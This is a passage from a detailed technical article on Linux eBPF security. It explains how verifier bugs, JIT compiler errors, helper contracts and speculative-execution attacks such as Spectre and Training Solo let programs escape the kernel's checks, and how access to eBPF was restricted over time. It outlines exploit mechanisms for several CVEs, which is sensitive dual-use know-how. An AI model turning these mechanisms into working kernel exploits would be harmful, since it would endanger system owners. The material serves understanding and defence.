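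The program in Borkmann's patch is a little less obvious than the one above. It puts 1,024 into a register and takes the remainder on division by 1,025, which is still 1,024. The verifier doesn't track remainders, so it records the register as unknown and has to consider both outcomes of two later comparisons, though each has only one possible outcome. It wrongly pruned the path that the machine always takes. Before the fix, the verifier accepted the program after processing 36 instructions. After the fix, it processed 49 and rejected the program.

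This bug was the first that Google's researchers found with a fuzzer called Buzzer. According to Google (2023), Buzzer generates about 35,000 programs a minute, runs the verifier-approved ones in a live kernel, and checks for behaviour that the verifier should have ruled out. According to OSV's *CVE-2023-2163* (2023), the bug let an attacker read and write arbitrary kernel memory and escape from a container, an isolated environment that shares the host's kernel.

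OSV lists kernels 5.4 and later as affected, although Borkmann traces the error to the original precision marks, which came one release earlier. The bug had been in the kernel for nearly four years when he wrote the fix in April 2023. Red Hat's *CVE-2023-2163* (2023) lists Linux 6.3 as the first fixed version.

In the program above, the verifier examined lines 5 to 8 once, with other values, but a pruning error can also make it skip code entirely. Tardy and Chaignon warn that the kernel can then delete instructions as unreachable even though the program does reach them.

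### CVE-2026-43030: a marker mistaken for a length

Even with every mark in place, the comparison itself can be wrong. One such error concerned pointers into packets.

A program that reads a packet directly must first check that the packet is long enough. It might compare a pointer 14 bytes past the packet's start with a pointer to its end. On the path where the first pointer is not past the end, the verifier records that 14 bytes are safe to read. A state with a shorter checked range is more general, so a stored state with 14 checked bytes covers a new one with 20, because any read that was safe with 14 is still safe with 20.

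On the path where the pointer does lie past the end, Linux 5.11 and later record a special marker in the field that otherwise holds the number of checked bytes. The verifier uses this marker to work out that repeating the test would give the same result. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-43030* (2026), an entry in a database run by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, reports that the comparison could accept a stored state with this marker as covering a new state with a real range. The kernel represents the marker as a negative number, so the comparison treated it as shorter than any real range.

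But the marker means that the pointer is not inside the packet, rather than that very few bytes were checked, and on the new path the pointer is inside. If the program repeated its test, the verifier would have followed only one branch on the stored path, and the machine would take the other branch on the new path. CIRCL published the entry in May 2026, and the fix went into Linux 7.0 and the stable series. By then the error had been in every release since 5.11.

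### Linked registers

The verifier tracks each register's range separately, which is why it rejects the safe program with two stack traces in one buffer. In simple cases, though, it also tracks how two registers are related. If a program copies r1 into r2 and a later check establishes that r1 is 5, r2 must be 5 as well. The verifier gives both registers the same identifier, and when a branch narrows the range of one, the verifier updates the other to match. For programs from sufficiently privileged users, it also links registers that differ by a constant, so if r2 is r1 + 1 and r1 turns out to be 5, r2 must be 6.

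The function that passes the information on is sync_linked_regs, formerly find_equal_scalars. In October 2024, *bpf: Fix incorrect delta propagation between linked registers* (Borkmann, 2024) fixed a bug in it that Nathaniel Theis of the security firm NCC Group had reported. The verifier stored the constant difference between the two registers but not whether a 32-bit or a 64-bit addition had produced it, and it always did the sum in 64 bits. If r1 was 2³² − 1 and the program had added 1 with a 32-bit instruction, the result wrapped round to 0, but the verifier recorded 2³².

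Borkmann's remedy was to stop linking registers after 32-bit additions. He noted that the verifier could instead keep separate flags for the two widths, at the price of complicating the function further, but none of the kernel's tests needed that. Developers later did add the 32-bit links back, with separate flags, and the error returned. Borkmann's March 2026 patch, *bpf: Fix sync_linked_regs regarding BPF_ADD_CONST32 zext propagation*, describes two ways in which it could happen, shown here below the original bug:

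| How the program made the registers | What a branch then reveals | Verifier's record | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| r2 = r1 + 1, in 32 bits | r1 is 2³² − 1 | r2 is 2³² | r2 is 0 |
| r7 = r6 + 5, in 32 bits | r6 is in [2³² − 4, 2³² − 1] | r7 is in [2³² + 1, 2³² + 4] | r7 is in [1, 4] |
| r7 = r6 + 1, in 32 bits; r8 = r6 + 2, in 64 bits | r7 is 2³² − 1 | r8 is 0 | r8 is 2³² |

In the second row, the verifier checked for the 32-bit flag on r6, the register that the branch had narrowed, but the flag was on r7, so the verifier failed to wrap the result to 32 bits. In the third, it found the flag on r7 and wrapped r8 to 32 bits, which the machine never did. A rule of always wrapping or never wrapping would therefore have been wrong in one of the two cases. The patch makes the verifier wrap the result if either register carries the 32-bit flag, and pass nothing on between a 32-bit link and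 a 64-bit one.

### CVE-2026-53081: the right difference from the wrong register

Links also complicate state pruning. Suppose a stored state has r3 = r2 + 10, while the new path has r3 = r4 + 10 and r2 is unrelated to r3 or r4. All three registers could hold any number in both states, so a verifier that compared them one at a time would find no difference.

If the program next checks that r2 is at most 20, the verifier concludes on the stored path that r3 is at most 30, and it may accept r3 as a position in a 48-byte value. On the new path, the check on r2 does not limit r3, which could be a billion. The stored state therefore covers the new one only if the relations between registers match as well as their ranges.

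Identifiers can differ between two paths, so the verifier matches them using a table that pairs each stored identifier with a new one. If r2 had identifier A in the stored state and B in the new one, the table pairs A with B. A register that differs from its source by a constant carries the source's identifier plus a flag. According to Borkmann's April 2026 fix, the table treated "A plus flag" as unrelated to A. The verifier could therefore pair A with B for r2, then "A plus flag" with "C plus flag" for r3, without detecting that A had been matched to both B and C. The fix also checks the identifiers with the flag removed.

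The security firm STAR Labs reported this bug. Borkmann traces it to the same change that caused the bug Theis found, which made the verifier more precise by linking registers whose values differ by a constant. Around the same time, Starovoitov (2026) merged a series of patches that loosened the comparison of links, so that leftover identifiers carried by only one register no longer block safe pruning. The verifier must still account for every link that remains meaningful.

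### Pointer types and CVE-2022-23222

A processor treats a pointer like any other 64-bit number. The verifier has to track which registers hold pointers and what each one points to, so it gives every register a type, such as a plain number or a pointer to the context, the stack, a map value, a packet or a network socket. The type determines what the program may do with the register's value. For example, the program may add a number to a map value pointer but not to a socket pointer.

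Some types also record that a pointer may be null. The map lookup in the packet counter returned one of these, so the program had to test it against zero before using it. If the program has copied such a pointer, testing one copy is enough, because the verifier gives all the copies the same identifier. Once a test rules out null for one copy, the verifier treats them all as ordinary pointers.

This works only if the copies really are the same, so the verifier must forbid arithmetic on a pointer that may be null. In CVE-2022-23222 it failed to do so for several types. Borkmann's January 2022 patch, written after he noticed the missing checks while auditing other code, gives an example with a ring buffer, a queue through which eBPF programs send data to user programs:

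1. The program asks a helper to reserve space in the ring buffer. The helper fails and returns null, which is 0, in r0.
2. The program copies r0 into r6.
3. It adds 1 to r0. The verifier should reject the program here.
4. It tests whether r0 is zero. The register holds 1, so the test shows that it isn't.
5. The verifier records both r0 and r6 as valid pointers to reserved memory, but r6 still holds 0.

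From this point the verifier approves reads and writes through r6 as if it pointed to real memory. Wang (2022), in *Linux Kernel eBPF Improper Input Validation Vulnerability*, reported that a local attacker could use the bug to run code with the kernel's privileges on Linux 5.8 or later, though most distributions had already disabled unprivileged BPF by default.

The bug arose because the function that simulates pointer arithmetic listed the types on which it was forbidden and allowed it on all others. Three separate features had since added new types that could be null, but nobody had added those types to the list. Borkmann's patch replaced the individual names with a call to a function that determines whether a type may be null, to catch every such type "today and in future". But that function was itself a list of eight types, so it would catch future types only if their developers remembered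 to add them.

The main kernel had by then adopted a more thorough solution. Luo's *Introduce composable bpf types* had replaced the paired types ("socket", "socket or null") with a single type and a separate "may be null" flag that works with any type. The verifier could then tell whether a pointer might be null by checking one bit, which closed CVE-2022-23222 without a dedicated fix. A second flag marked memory as read-only. This fixed another bug, in which programs could write to kernel variables they were only meant to read, because a helper gave them a pointer whose type did not prevent writing.

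The flags made a new mistake possible, because code often strips them off to find a pointer's basic type and must then check them separately. When "buffer" and "buffer or null" were separate types, code that checked for the first could not match the second by accident. In 2026 Tang fixed a place where the verifier did not check the flags after stripping them. It let programs read through a buffer pointer that might be null without first testing it, which could crash the kernel. Tang traced the error to Luo's series.

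### Which way the defaults fail

When a program computes a remainder, the verifier records the result as unknown. This makes the analysis less precise but keeps it sound, which is why omitting a case from the verifier's arithmetic is often harmless.

State pruning and the old list of pointer types were permissive by default. The verifier treated a number without a precision mark as irrelevant and a pointer type missing from the list as safe for arithmetic. So whenever developers added a feature and overlooked one of these rules, the verifier became more permissive without breaking existing programs, which made the mistake easy to miss.

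Missing precision marks have repeatedly led the verifier to skip paths it should have checked. Programs often save a register on the stack and load it back later, and developers extended the verifier to track saved numbers smaller than eight bytes. Chaignon found in *bpf: Fix incorrect state pruning for <8B spill/fill* that the backward walk, which marks the registers whose exact values matter, still skipped these small slots. If a program saved a 2 on one path and a 3 on another, the mark never reached the original register, and the verifier could treat the two paths as equivalent.

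Atomic instructions caused a similar problem. Some of them change a number in memory and return the old one in a register, in a single uninterruptible step. Borkmann reported in a patch of 31 March 2026 that the backward walk treated these instructions as ordinary writes to memory, in which the register only supplies a value. So when the register had received a number from the stack, the walk left that stack slot unmarked.

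Linked registers also broke the pruning code's assumption that a register the program would not read again could never carry a precision mark. The assumption held until marks began to spread along links. A March 2026 fix (Linux kernel, 2026) accounts for this when it collects linked registers.

The verifier sets its marks by walking back from the instructions that use a number, so the marks in a stored state are complete only once it has checked everything that follows. In a loop over items supplied by the kernel, the verifier can return to the top before it has checked the whole loop body, when the marks may still be incomplete. Zingerman describes a program in which the stored state had no mark on r7 because the verifier had not yet reached the code that used it. The verifier judged the current state equal to the stored one and missed an unsafe memory access.

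Zingerman's fix was to compare states in such loops exactly, regardless of their marks. This was too strict even for a loop that only counts its iterations, because every pass produces a new number, and so a new state, until the verifier reaches its instruction limit. He therefore made the verifier discard the ranges of numbers that had no precision mark at the end of the previous pass. This lets it accept ordinary loops again, but adds another rule that depends on the marks.

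## How a correctly verified program can still be unsafe: compilers, helpers and speculative execution

Most of the bugs described so far made the verifier's analysis of the bytecode incorrect. But even when its analysis is correct, the verifier can accept a program that takes over the machine, because the processor runs machine code that the JIT compiler produces from the bytecode. That code calls kernel functions that the verifier has not examined, and the processor sometimes executes instructions before determining whether the program will reach them.

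### Jumps that land in the wrong place

The JIT compiler translates instructions one by one, but jumps are awkward to translate because their distances are in instructions in bytecode and in bytes in machine code. On x86 processors (the Intel and AMD family in most PCs and servers), instructions differ in length, including the jumps themselves. A short jump takes two bytes and reaches about 128 bytes in either direction. A long jump takes five or six bytes and can reach anywhere in the program.

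The compiler therefore needs the distances to choose the forms, but the distances depend on which forms it chooses, so it works in repeated passes. It starts with a high estimate of every instruction's position, generates the code, records the new positions in a table and starts again. Jumps that are close enough to their targets switch to the short form, which brings other jumps close enough to switch too. When the program's total length stops changing, the compiler treats the positions as final and writes out the code.

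In CVE-2021-29154, the positions could still be moving at that point. The compiler assumed that the distance between a jump and its target could never grow from one pass to the next. Krysiuk, in *bpf, x86*, the patch for the bug, explains why it could. When the compiler reached a backward jump, it had already updated the target's position for the current pass but not the jump's own, so it subtracted positions that belonged to different passes. Here is an invented case:

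| | Target's position, this pass | Jump's position, previous pass | Distance computed | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 1,000 | 1,120 | 120 | 120 |
| The next pass | 980 | 1,120 | 140 | 120 |

Between the two passes, the code before the target shrinks by 20 bytes. The jump also moves down by 20 bytes, but the table still lists the jump's old position. A distance of 140 bytes is too far for the short form, so the compiler switches to the long form and the code grows by three bytes. If another part of the program shrinks by three bytes in the same pass, the total size stays the same and the compiler stops too early.

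Suppose the same thing happens while the compiler writes the final code: one block grows by three bytes and a later block shrinks by three. A forward jump to a point between the two blocks will land three bytes short, because the compiler used the old table to calculate the jump's distance. If it lands in the middle of an instruction, the processor will read the remaining bytes as a different instruction. The program can then run code that the verifier never checked, even though the verifier approved the jump to its original target.

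Krysiuk (2021), in *Linux kernel incorrect computation of branch displacements in BPF JIT compiler*, reported working demonstrations on 32-bit and 64-bit x86 in which an unprivileged user ran their own code in kernel mode. The patches left the faulty algorithm alone. They made the compiler check, as it writes the final code, that the positions have really settled, and reject the program if they haven't. This could turn away some harmless programs, but it is much easier to see that the check is right than to see that the repeated passes always converge. (A formal proof of the whole compiler would go further, and researchers have produced such proofs for some processors.)

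### A range that was safe until the compiler used it

In CVE-2022-49985 the verifier passed the compiler a wrong conclusion. An eBPF program can transfer control to another program by giving its position in a map of programs. Normally the machine code checks at run time that the position exists. If the verifier has established that the position is a constant within the map, the compiler can instead look up the other program in advance and write a direct jump to it.

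The verifier checked whether a constant was within the map by comparing it with a tnum for all the valid positions. A map with three entries has positions 0, 1 and 2. The tightest tnum for these is 00??, which also includes 3. A program that used position 3 therefore passed the test, and the compiler read past the end of the array. The kernel's description, which the security company Rapid7 reproduces, credits a fuzzer run by someone named Hsin-Wei. The fuzzer's report shows that the bad read happened while the kernel was loading the program, before the program ran. The fix compares the constant directly with the number of entries.

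If the tnum had been used to summarize what a register might hold, the extra number would only have made the analysis less precise. But the verifier used it as a list of what the program was allowed to do, so the extra number permitted something that should have been forbidden. The direction of the approximation has to match how the tnum is used, and the tnum doesn't record which use is intended.

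### Constants that double as code

A correct compiler can also help an attacker. When a program puts a constant into a register, the compiler copies that constant into the machine code, so whoever writes the program chooses some of the bytes in the kernel's executable memory. JIT spraying means loading many programs whose constants would form useful instructions if the processor started reading at the wrong byte. The attacker still needs a second bug to make the processor jump to those instructions, but no longer needs another way to get code into the kernel.

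By 2016, kernels could prevent the processor from executing user memory while in kernel mode, and could protect the kernel's own code from changes. Kees Cook points out on his blog, codeblog, that these defences made any place where a user could inject content into executable kernel memory a very attractive target, including the eBPF compiler.

After Keegan McAllister published the original work on BPF JIT spraying, most of the compilers began to make their output read-only, start it at a random position in the page and fill the rest with instructions that trap. In May 2016 Borkmann added constant blinding. For each constant, the kernel picks a random number, combines the two with XOR and puts the result in the code instead. If the program adds 5 (0101) to r1 and the random number is 12 (1100), the code becomes:

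1. Put 9 (1001) into a hidden register.
2. XOR the hidden register with 12, which gives 5.
3. Add the hidden register to r1.

The program still adds 5, but the numbers in memory are now 9 and 12, which its author could not have predicted. Blinding makes programs longer and slower, and it was off by default when it was added to the kernel. Administrators can turn it on for unprivileged users' programs or for everyone's.

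### Contracts that the verifier takes on trust

The verifier checks a call to a helper only against the helper's declaration of its arguments and result. *SoK*, a 2025 survey of memory safety in eBPF by Huang, Sampson and colleagues, gives the example of a helper that converts text to a number. Its declaration describes the first argument as a pointer to memory and the second as the size of that memory, so the verifier rejects a call that passes a short piece of text and gives its size as 100 bytes.

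A program that uses the ring buffer reserves a block, fills it, and then calls one helper to submit the block or another to discard it. The declarations for both helpers required a pointer to allocated memory, but included no size or anything else that the verifier could use to check where in that memory the pointer was. In CVE-2021-4204, a program could reserve a block, move the pointer beyond its end and pass it to either helper. The verifier approved the call because it matched the declaration, and the helper then operated on memory outside the block. An attacker could use this to run code in the kernel.

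Huang and colleagues argue that the verifier should have rejected a call it could not check. Here again, the verifier's default was to allow a call when the declaration left something unspecified. Huang and colleagues also note that most helpers do little checking of their own, on the assumption that the verifier has done it. A check can therefore be missed because each side leaves it to the other, as the two bounds functions did in CVE-2021-3490. In this case, though, one side is a growing collection of ordinary kernel functions written by many people.

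### A file that the kernel gave back twice

Contracts also cover how long objects last. The kernel counts the references to many of its objects and frees an object when its count reaches zero. If code releases a reference it doesn't hold, the kernel may free the object and reuse its memory while other code still uses the old address. Programmers call this a use-after-free.

CVE-2016-4557 was a bug of this kind in the verifier's own code. The verifier has to find the map behind each file descriptor in a program's bytecode. If a descriptor turned out to belong to something other than a map, the kernel reported an error. Horn found that two functions then each gave back the same reference:

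| | References to the file |
|---|---|
| The user's process has the file open | 1 |
| The verifier borrows it to see what it is | 2 |
| The inner function finds that it isn't a map and gives it back | 1 |
| The outer function gives it back again | 0, so the kernel frees it |

The process still has the file open, but the kernel has freed the object behind it. This happens only if the process shares its table of open files, for example with another thread, because otherwise the kernel skips the reference counting to save time. An unprivileged user could exploit the error to become root, which according to Red Hat became possible once the kernel let users load programs without administrative rights. The US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2016-4557* lists kernels before 4.5.5 as affected.

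The verifier correctly rejected this program, which never ran. A proof that the verifier is sound would not have ruled out the bug, because it would not cover what the verifier's own code does to kernel memory while checking a program. The verifier is itself a large C program that reads an attacker's input in kernel mode.

### How many bugs lie outside the verifier

Mohamed, Wang and Ravindran (2023), in *Understanding the Security of Linux eBPF Subsystem*, sorted the CVEs related to eBPF from "the past two years" by component. They don't give the total, but they mention eight verifier bugs, and eight is 44.4% of 18. The other percentages then come out as whole numbers too:

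| Component | Share of CVEs | Number this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 44.4% | 8 |
| Helpers | 16.7% | 3 |
| Core eBPF code | 11.1% | 2 |
| JIT compilers | 5.6% | 1 |
| Others | 22.2% | 4 |

On these figures, a perfect verifier would have left more than half of the bugs in place, although Mohamed and colleagues add that kernel developers could fix several of those inside the verifier.

The sample is too small to support much more than that, and it includes only one compiler bug. The period it covers is also imprecise, because two of the six verifier bugs listed by number date from 2020 and the paper came out in August 2023. The categories depend on judgement too. Mohamed and colleagues count CVE-2021-4204 as a verifier bug, but it could just as reasonably be attributed to the helpers' declarations, which would make the split seven to four. They also classify CVE-2022-23222, which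 involves pointers that might be null, as a range-tracking error.

Huang and colleagues give larger numbers but don't break them down by component. They count 325 memory errors in eBPF reported since 2016 by Syzbot, which automatically fuzzes the kernel. More than half date from 2023 or later, and 45 had no fix when they wrote. eBPF ranked fourth among kernel subsystems by number of such reports. Huang and colleagues infer that every one of these bugs involved a program that got past the verifier, which seems too strong, because the double release above happened while the verifier was rejecting a program. They also looked closely at 85 Syzbot reports and 17 CVEs from 2024, and found three kinds of weakness: wrong checks, missing checks, and checks that covered the bytecode but not the rest of the subsystem.

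### Paths that the processor only guesses at

Even if all this software were correct, the processor could still do things that the verifier's simulation leaves out. Fetching a value from main memory takes hundreds of times longer than an addition, so when a branch depends on such a value, the processor saves time by guessing the outcome and executing ahead. This is called speculative execution. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results and goes back to the branch.

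However, whatever the discarded instructions loaded from memory stays in the cache, a small, fast store of recently used data. Suppose a program checks that a position is below 16 and then reads that byte of a 16-byte array. The verifier correctly concludes that the read is always in bounds. But if the position is 5,000 and the processor guesses that the check will succeed, it briefly reads a byte of someone else's memory. If the next instruction uses this byte to choose another address to load, the data from that address stays in the cache. Loading from the cache is faster, so an attacker can later time a set of loads, see which is quick and work out the byte.

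Researchers published this family of attacks, Spectre, in January 2018, and the original work used eBPF. An attacker needs a suitable sequence of instructions inside the kernel. Finding one in the kernel's own code is hard, but eBPF let an ordinary user supply it. Horn demonstrated this with a program that satisfied the verifier's rules. In another variant, the kernel's eBPF interpreter provided the instructions, so kernel developers added an option to build Linux without the interpreter.

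Three variants matter most here:

- In Spectre v1, the processor guesses wrongly whether it will take a branch, as in the example above.
- In Spectre v2, it guesses wrongly where an indirect branch leads, meaning a jump whose destination is in a register or in memory.
- In Spectre v4, it reads a memory location before an earlier write to the same place has finished, and so briefly works with the old contents.

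Processor makers have fixed some related attacks in hardware. According to *Mitigating Spectre-PHT using Speculation Barriers in Linux BPF* (2024), attacks that stay within one protection domain still need software defences. An eBPF program is in the same protection domain as the kernel because it shares the kernel's memory and privileges. Web browsers deal with the same problem largely by running different sites in separate processes, which leaves less sensitive data within an attacker's reach. The kernel can't isolate eBPF programs this way without losing the speed that is the reason for using eBPF.

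### Verifying what cannot happen

The limits on pointer arithmetic from 2019 cover the 16-byte array, because they force an excessive offset to zero even during a wrong guess. They don't help when a wrong guess changes what kind of value a register holds. Consider a program in which r6 starts as a valid pointer, r9 holds a number that the attacker chose, and r0 comes from slow memory:

1. If r0 is not 0, jump to line 3.
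2. Copy r9 into r6.
3. If r0 is not 1, jump to line 5.
4. Read the byte that r6 points to.
5. Exit.

Line 2 runs only if r0 is 0, and line 4 runs only if r0 is 1. No real run can include both, so r6 is always a valid pointer at line 4, and the verifier correctly accepts the program. But the processor predicts each branch separately. If it predicts that neither jump will happen, it runs line 2 and then line 4, and reads from an address the attacker chose.

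*An Analysis of Speculative Type Confusion Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2021) searched the Linux kernel for speculative type confusion and found exploitable leaks. It also found many places that could become exploitable through a change as innocuous as one in coding style. It concluded that defences should not depend on spotting bad patterns in code.

The kernel had a better option for eBPF because the verifier already explored a program's paths. Since 2021, the verifier has also simulated the processor's wrong guesses about branches when it checks programs from unprivileged users. If its analysis shows that a branch can go only one way, it still follows the other way, marks that path as speculative and applies its usual rules. In the program above, it follows the path through lines 2 and 4 and finds a read that uses a plain number as a pointer.

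At first the verifier rejected the whole program when this happened, which was another source of false rejections because no real run could do any harm. *Mitigating Spectre-PHT using Speculation Barriers in Linux BPF* proposed inserting a speculation barrier instead, an instruction that makes the processor wait until it has determined which branch to take. The verifier already used barriers against Spectre v4, and the Linux kernel change *bpf, arm64, powerpc* extended them to cover v1 so that the verifier could later rely on them for both. At that stage, users would notice only that unprivileged BPF ran slower on PowerPC processors, which need an additional instruction to cover v1.

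Simulating speculative paths adds work to an already complicated verifier. In December 2025 Yinhao Hu reported that a fuzzer had triggered a warning inside the verifier with a program that called a memory-writing helper on a speculative path. The verifier's code had assumed that only direct writes could need a certain kind of barrier. The warning was a false alarm, but it came from the same sort of unchecked assumption as several of the soundness bugs. It is also hard to tell when the list of hardware effects is complete. In an October 2021 exchange with Borkmann, the risk of speculative side channels was the reason given for turning off unprivileged BPF by default.

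### Training Solo

In May 2025, *Training Solo*, by Wiebing and Giuffrida, showed that even a seccomp filter written in classic BPF could help an attacker read the kernel's memory. Any user can still load classic BPF programs, because seccomp filters use them. These programs have two 32-bit registers, can jump only forwards and cannot follow pointers, so they cannot themselves carry out the reads that a Spectre attack needs.

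Their attacks are forms of Spectre v2. The processor guesses where an indirect branch leads, using a predictor that learns from earlier branches. In the original attack, a user program trained the predictor so that the kernel would briefly jump to the wrong place, where existing code would leak a secret. Processor makers responded by preventing what the predictor learns in user mode from steering branches in kernel mode. It seemed that an attacker could get around a perfect separation only by running their own code inside the kernel, and most systems no longer let ordinary users load eBPF programs.

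Wiebing and Giuffrida made the kernel train itself. A seccomp filter runs in kernel mode, so its branches count as kernel branches. They describe three ways to exploit this or similar effects:

| What misleads the predictor | Result |
|---|---|
| The recent history of branches, which a filter can shape through its pattern of jumps | Leaked kernel memory at 1.7 KB per second on one of Intel's newest processors |
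| Two indirect branches in the kernel whose addresses look alike to the predictor | No complete attack, but 898 pieces of kernel code that might serve in one |
| An ordinary jump with a fixed destination, which on some Intel processors affects predictions for indirect branches | Leaked kernel memory at up to 17 KB per second |

The researchers used the last of these attacks to recover the hash of the root password in 60 seconds on average. The attack relied on a hardware flaw, CVE-2024-28956, which affects several generations of Intel's Core and Xeon processors, according to *Training Solo*, a summary by the researchers' group, VUSec in Amsterdam. On one of those generations, the researchers also leaked memory from a host machine to a virtual machine running on it.

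Intel confirmed the findings and assigned CVE numbers to two hardware flaws. Its engineers discovered that one of them also broke the separation between virtual machines and their hosts. Arm confirmed that the history attack applied to some of its processors. AMD said its existing defences were enough, which fits the experiments, since the kernel's indirect branches did not execute speculatively on the two recent AMD processors that Wiebing and Giuffrida tested.

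The filter in these attacks breaks no verifier's rules, since it reads only what it is allowed to read and it terminates. The attacker only needs it to run a series of branches in kernel mode, which every useful filter does. A filter makes the attack much easier because the attacker can write whatever jumps they need, but it isn't essential. VUSec reports that Google researchers later described kernel code that could shape the branch history without a filter, and Wiebing and Giuffrida found a usable attack on the hardware flaw that relied only on jumps in the kernel itself.

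Wiebing and Giuffrida ruled out taking classic BPF away from ordinary users because too much software depends on it, including Docker. Sneddon's *x86/bpf* instead changed the JIT compiler so that, on processors that need it, a classic program from an unprivileged user ends by clearing the branch history. Intel also created a new instruction that stops later predictions from using earlier history. Hansen (2025), in *Merge tag 'ibti-hisory-for-linus-2025-05-06'*, submitted both changes to the main kernel and explained that they skip processes with full administrative rights, which can reach anything anyway. OSV's *CVE-2025-37948* (2025) describes a matching change for 64-bit Arm processors. To counter the faster attack, Intel and kernel engineers moved vulnerable indirect branches to addresses where the flaw does not affect them, and Intel issued new microcode, the updatable low-level code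 inside the processor.

### Predictions left behind by old programs

Another problem surfaced in 2026 and made JIT spraying possible again. Since Linux 5.18, the kernel has packed many small compiled programs into one large block of executable memory and reused a program's space after unloading it. According to NVD's entry for *CVE-2026-64508*, the branch predictor may still hold the destinations of indirect jumps in the old program. When the kernel jumps into a new program in the same space, the processor can briefly run code at one of those destinations. That address may now be in the middle of an instruction, at a constant that the new program's author chose to act as code.

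JIT spraying used to require a second bug to send the processor to the wrong byte. Here, a branch misprediction briefly sends it there without one. The kernel now flushes the branch predictor before it reuses the memory, but only for programs small enough to share a block. The developers assumed that classic BPF programs, the ones that unprivileged users can load, are always that small. This time the kernel checks the assumption and issues a warning if it is false.

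OSV's *CVE-2026-64507* (2026) covers the x86 part of the fix. *Backports available* (Gupta, July 2026) announced versions of the fix for kernels as far back as 6.1. The fix does not apply to kernels before 5.18, because they don't pack programs together. They may still be vulnerable, since Gupta wrote in a follow-up that packing only makes the attacks easier and that these kernels need a fresh assessment.

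The processor also has to clean its predictor at the right moment. In August, The Hacker News (2026) reported an attack by Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan of MIT that does not involve BPF. They timed a hardware interrupt to arrive after the processor had cleaned its predictor but before the kernel used it, which let them train the predictor again. On an older AMD processor with all of Linux's default defences against Spectre v2, they read kernel memory at about five bytes per second and reached the file of password hashes in five of ten attempts.

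## How Linux narrowed who may load eBPF programs

Kernel developers fixed these bugs one at a time, and they also limited who could exploit the next one by restricting who may load eBPF programs. Linux began allowing every user of a machine to load them in 2016 but disabled this by default in 2022. Since then, developers have added ways to grant the right more selectively.

| Release | Date | Change |
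|---|---|---|
| Linux 4.4 | January 2016 | Any user may load socket filters unless an administrator forbids it |
| Linux 5.8 | August 2020 | A separate privilege, CAP_BPF, covers eBPF |
| Linux 5.13 | June 2021 | Whoever builds a kernel can choose to keep ordinary users out by default |
| Linux 5.16 | January 2022 | Keeping them out becomes the standard choice |
| Ubuntu 16.04, 18.04 and 20.04 | March 2022 | Ubuntu applies the same default to its older releases |
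| Linux 6.9 | May 2024 | BPF tokens let an administrator delegate eBPF rights to containers |

### Opening eBPF to every user

At first only root could call bpf(). A comment in the code described this limit as temporary, pending a clean security audit. In October 2015, Starovoitov's *bpf: unprivileged* proposed lifting the limit. His patches made the verifier stop programs from leaking kernel addresses to their users, which he considered the only change still needed. His cover letter did not mention an audit, but it reported that fuzzing had so far found only one verifier bug.

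At first, ordinary users could load only socket filters, which read packets and keep or drop them, and those filters could call only a handful of helpers. The only pointer arithmetic they could do was to add a constant to the stack pointer. This restriction would have blocked an attack like Paul's, which needs to add a wrong number to a map pointer. Linux later relaxed it, and by January 2019 unprivileged programs could do enough pointer arithmetic that Borkmann introduced run-time limits on it.

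Starovoitov asked reviewers to look for flaws in the patches, and Borkmann found one within an hour and a half. Each packet carries a scratch area that different parts of the kernel use in turn. This area could still hold kernel pointers from earlier processing, and a socket filter could copy them into a map, where the filter's user could read them.

They also argued about whether administrators needed a switch. The first version of the patches included one that kept ordinary users out by default, but Starovoitov proposed dropping it. He argued that classic BPF had no such switch, so the only reason to give eBPF one was fear. He also saw no need for a special privilege, because one user's programs could not affect other users or the machine. He compared eBPF with the kernel's performance counters, which have a graded setting because some of them can reveal other users' data, and wrote that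 for BPF "there are no hw implications to deal with". Horn's Spectre demonstration proved him wrong about two years later.

Cook (2015), a security engineer on Chrome OS, wanted to keep the switch. He pointed out that with only a build-time option, users would be stuck with their distribution's choice. Ingo Molnar, another kernel developer, added that some users would want to reduce their exposure to attack, and suggested a switch that allowed access by default. Starovoitov agreed, and the version he got into the kernel had a setting called unprivileged_bpf_disabled, which started at 0. Once an administrator set it to 1, it stayed at 1 until the machine restarted. The change arrived in Linux 4.4, according to the Linux man-pages.

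### A privilege for eBPF alone

Linux divides the powers of root into a few dozen capabilities, which an administrator can give to programs separately. Until 2020, everything in eBPF beyond socket filters required CAP_SYS_ADMIN, a capability so broad that it comes close to full root. Starovoitov (2020), in *Introduce CAP_BPF*, split the eBPF part off:

| Capabilities held | What the holder may do |
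|---|---|
| CAP_BPF | Create most types of map, and load programs that choose which socket receives a packet |
| CAP_BPF and CAP_NET_ADMIN | Load networking programs |
| CAP_BPF and CAP_PERFMON | Load tracing programs |
| CAP_SYS_ADMIN | All of these, so that older software keeps working |

He had called such a privilege unnecessary in 2015, but now he gave practical reasons for adding it. A service could give up CAP_SYS_ADMIN and keep only the privileges it needed, so it could no longer interfere with another service's programs and maps. Networking programs would be safer because, without CAP_PERFMON, the verifier would still stop them from leaking pointers or reading arbitrary kernel memory. Fuzzers could also test more of the verifier than they had been able to reach as unprivileged users.

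As a side effect, CAP_BPF gives its holder more verifier features to use, including loops and calls between eBPF functions, and so more places to look for bugs. Starovoitov (2020), in *bpf: implement CAP_BPF*, explained that CAP_PERFMON also turns off the verifier's defences against Spectre. Those defences stay on for a networking program that has only CAP_BPF and CAP_NET_ADMIN.

### Off by default

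In May 2021 Borkmann added a third value to the 2015 setting:

| Value | May ordinary users call bpf()? | Can an administrator change it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | No | Not until the machine restarts |
| 2 | No | Yes |

The same patch added a build option that makes a kernel start at 2 instead of 0. Distributors had to select it themselves. Within three weeks, Ubuntu's engineers proposed doing so, and Righi (2021) approved the change after they had tested that root could still load programs. Kernels were easy to miss, though. The bug report *impish/linux-gcp* on Launchpad, Ubuntu's bug tracker, records that the Google Cloud version of Ubuntu 21.10 still needed the option.

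In October 2021 Pawan Gupta, an engineer at Intel, proposed that the main kernel stop unprivileged users from loading eBPF programs by default. He gave Spectre as the reason, and one of his three references was CVE-2021-3490, the bug in which two functions each left the 32-bit bounds for the other to update. Borkmann (2021) objected that this bug was unrelated to speculative execution, and suggested applying the new default only to processors vulnerable to Spectre.

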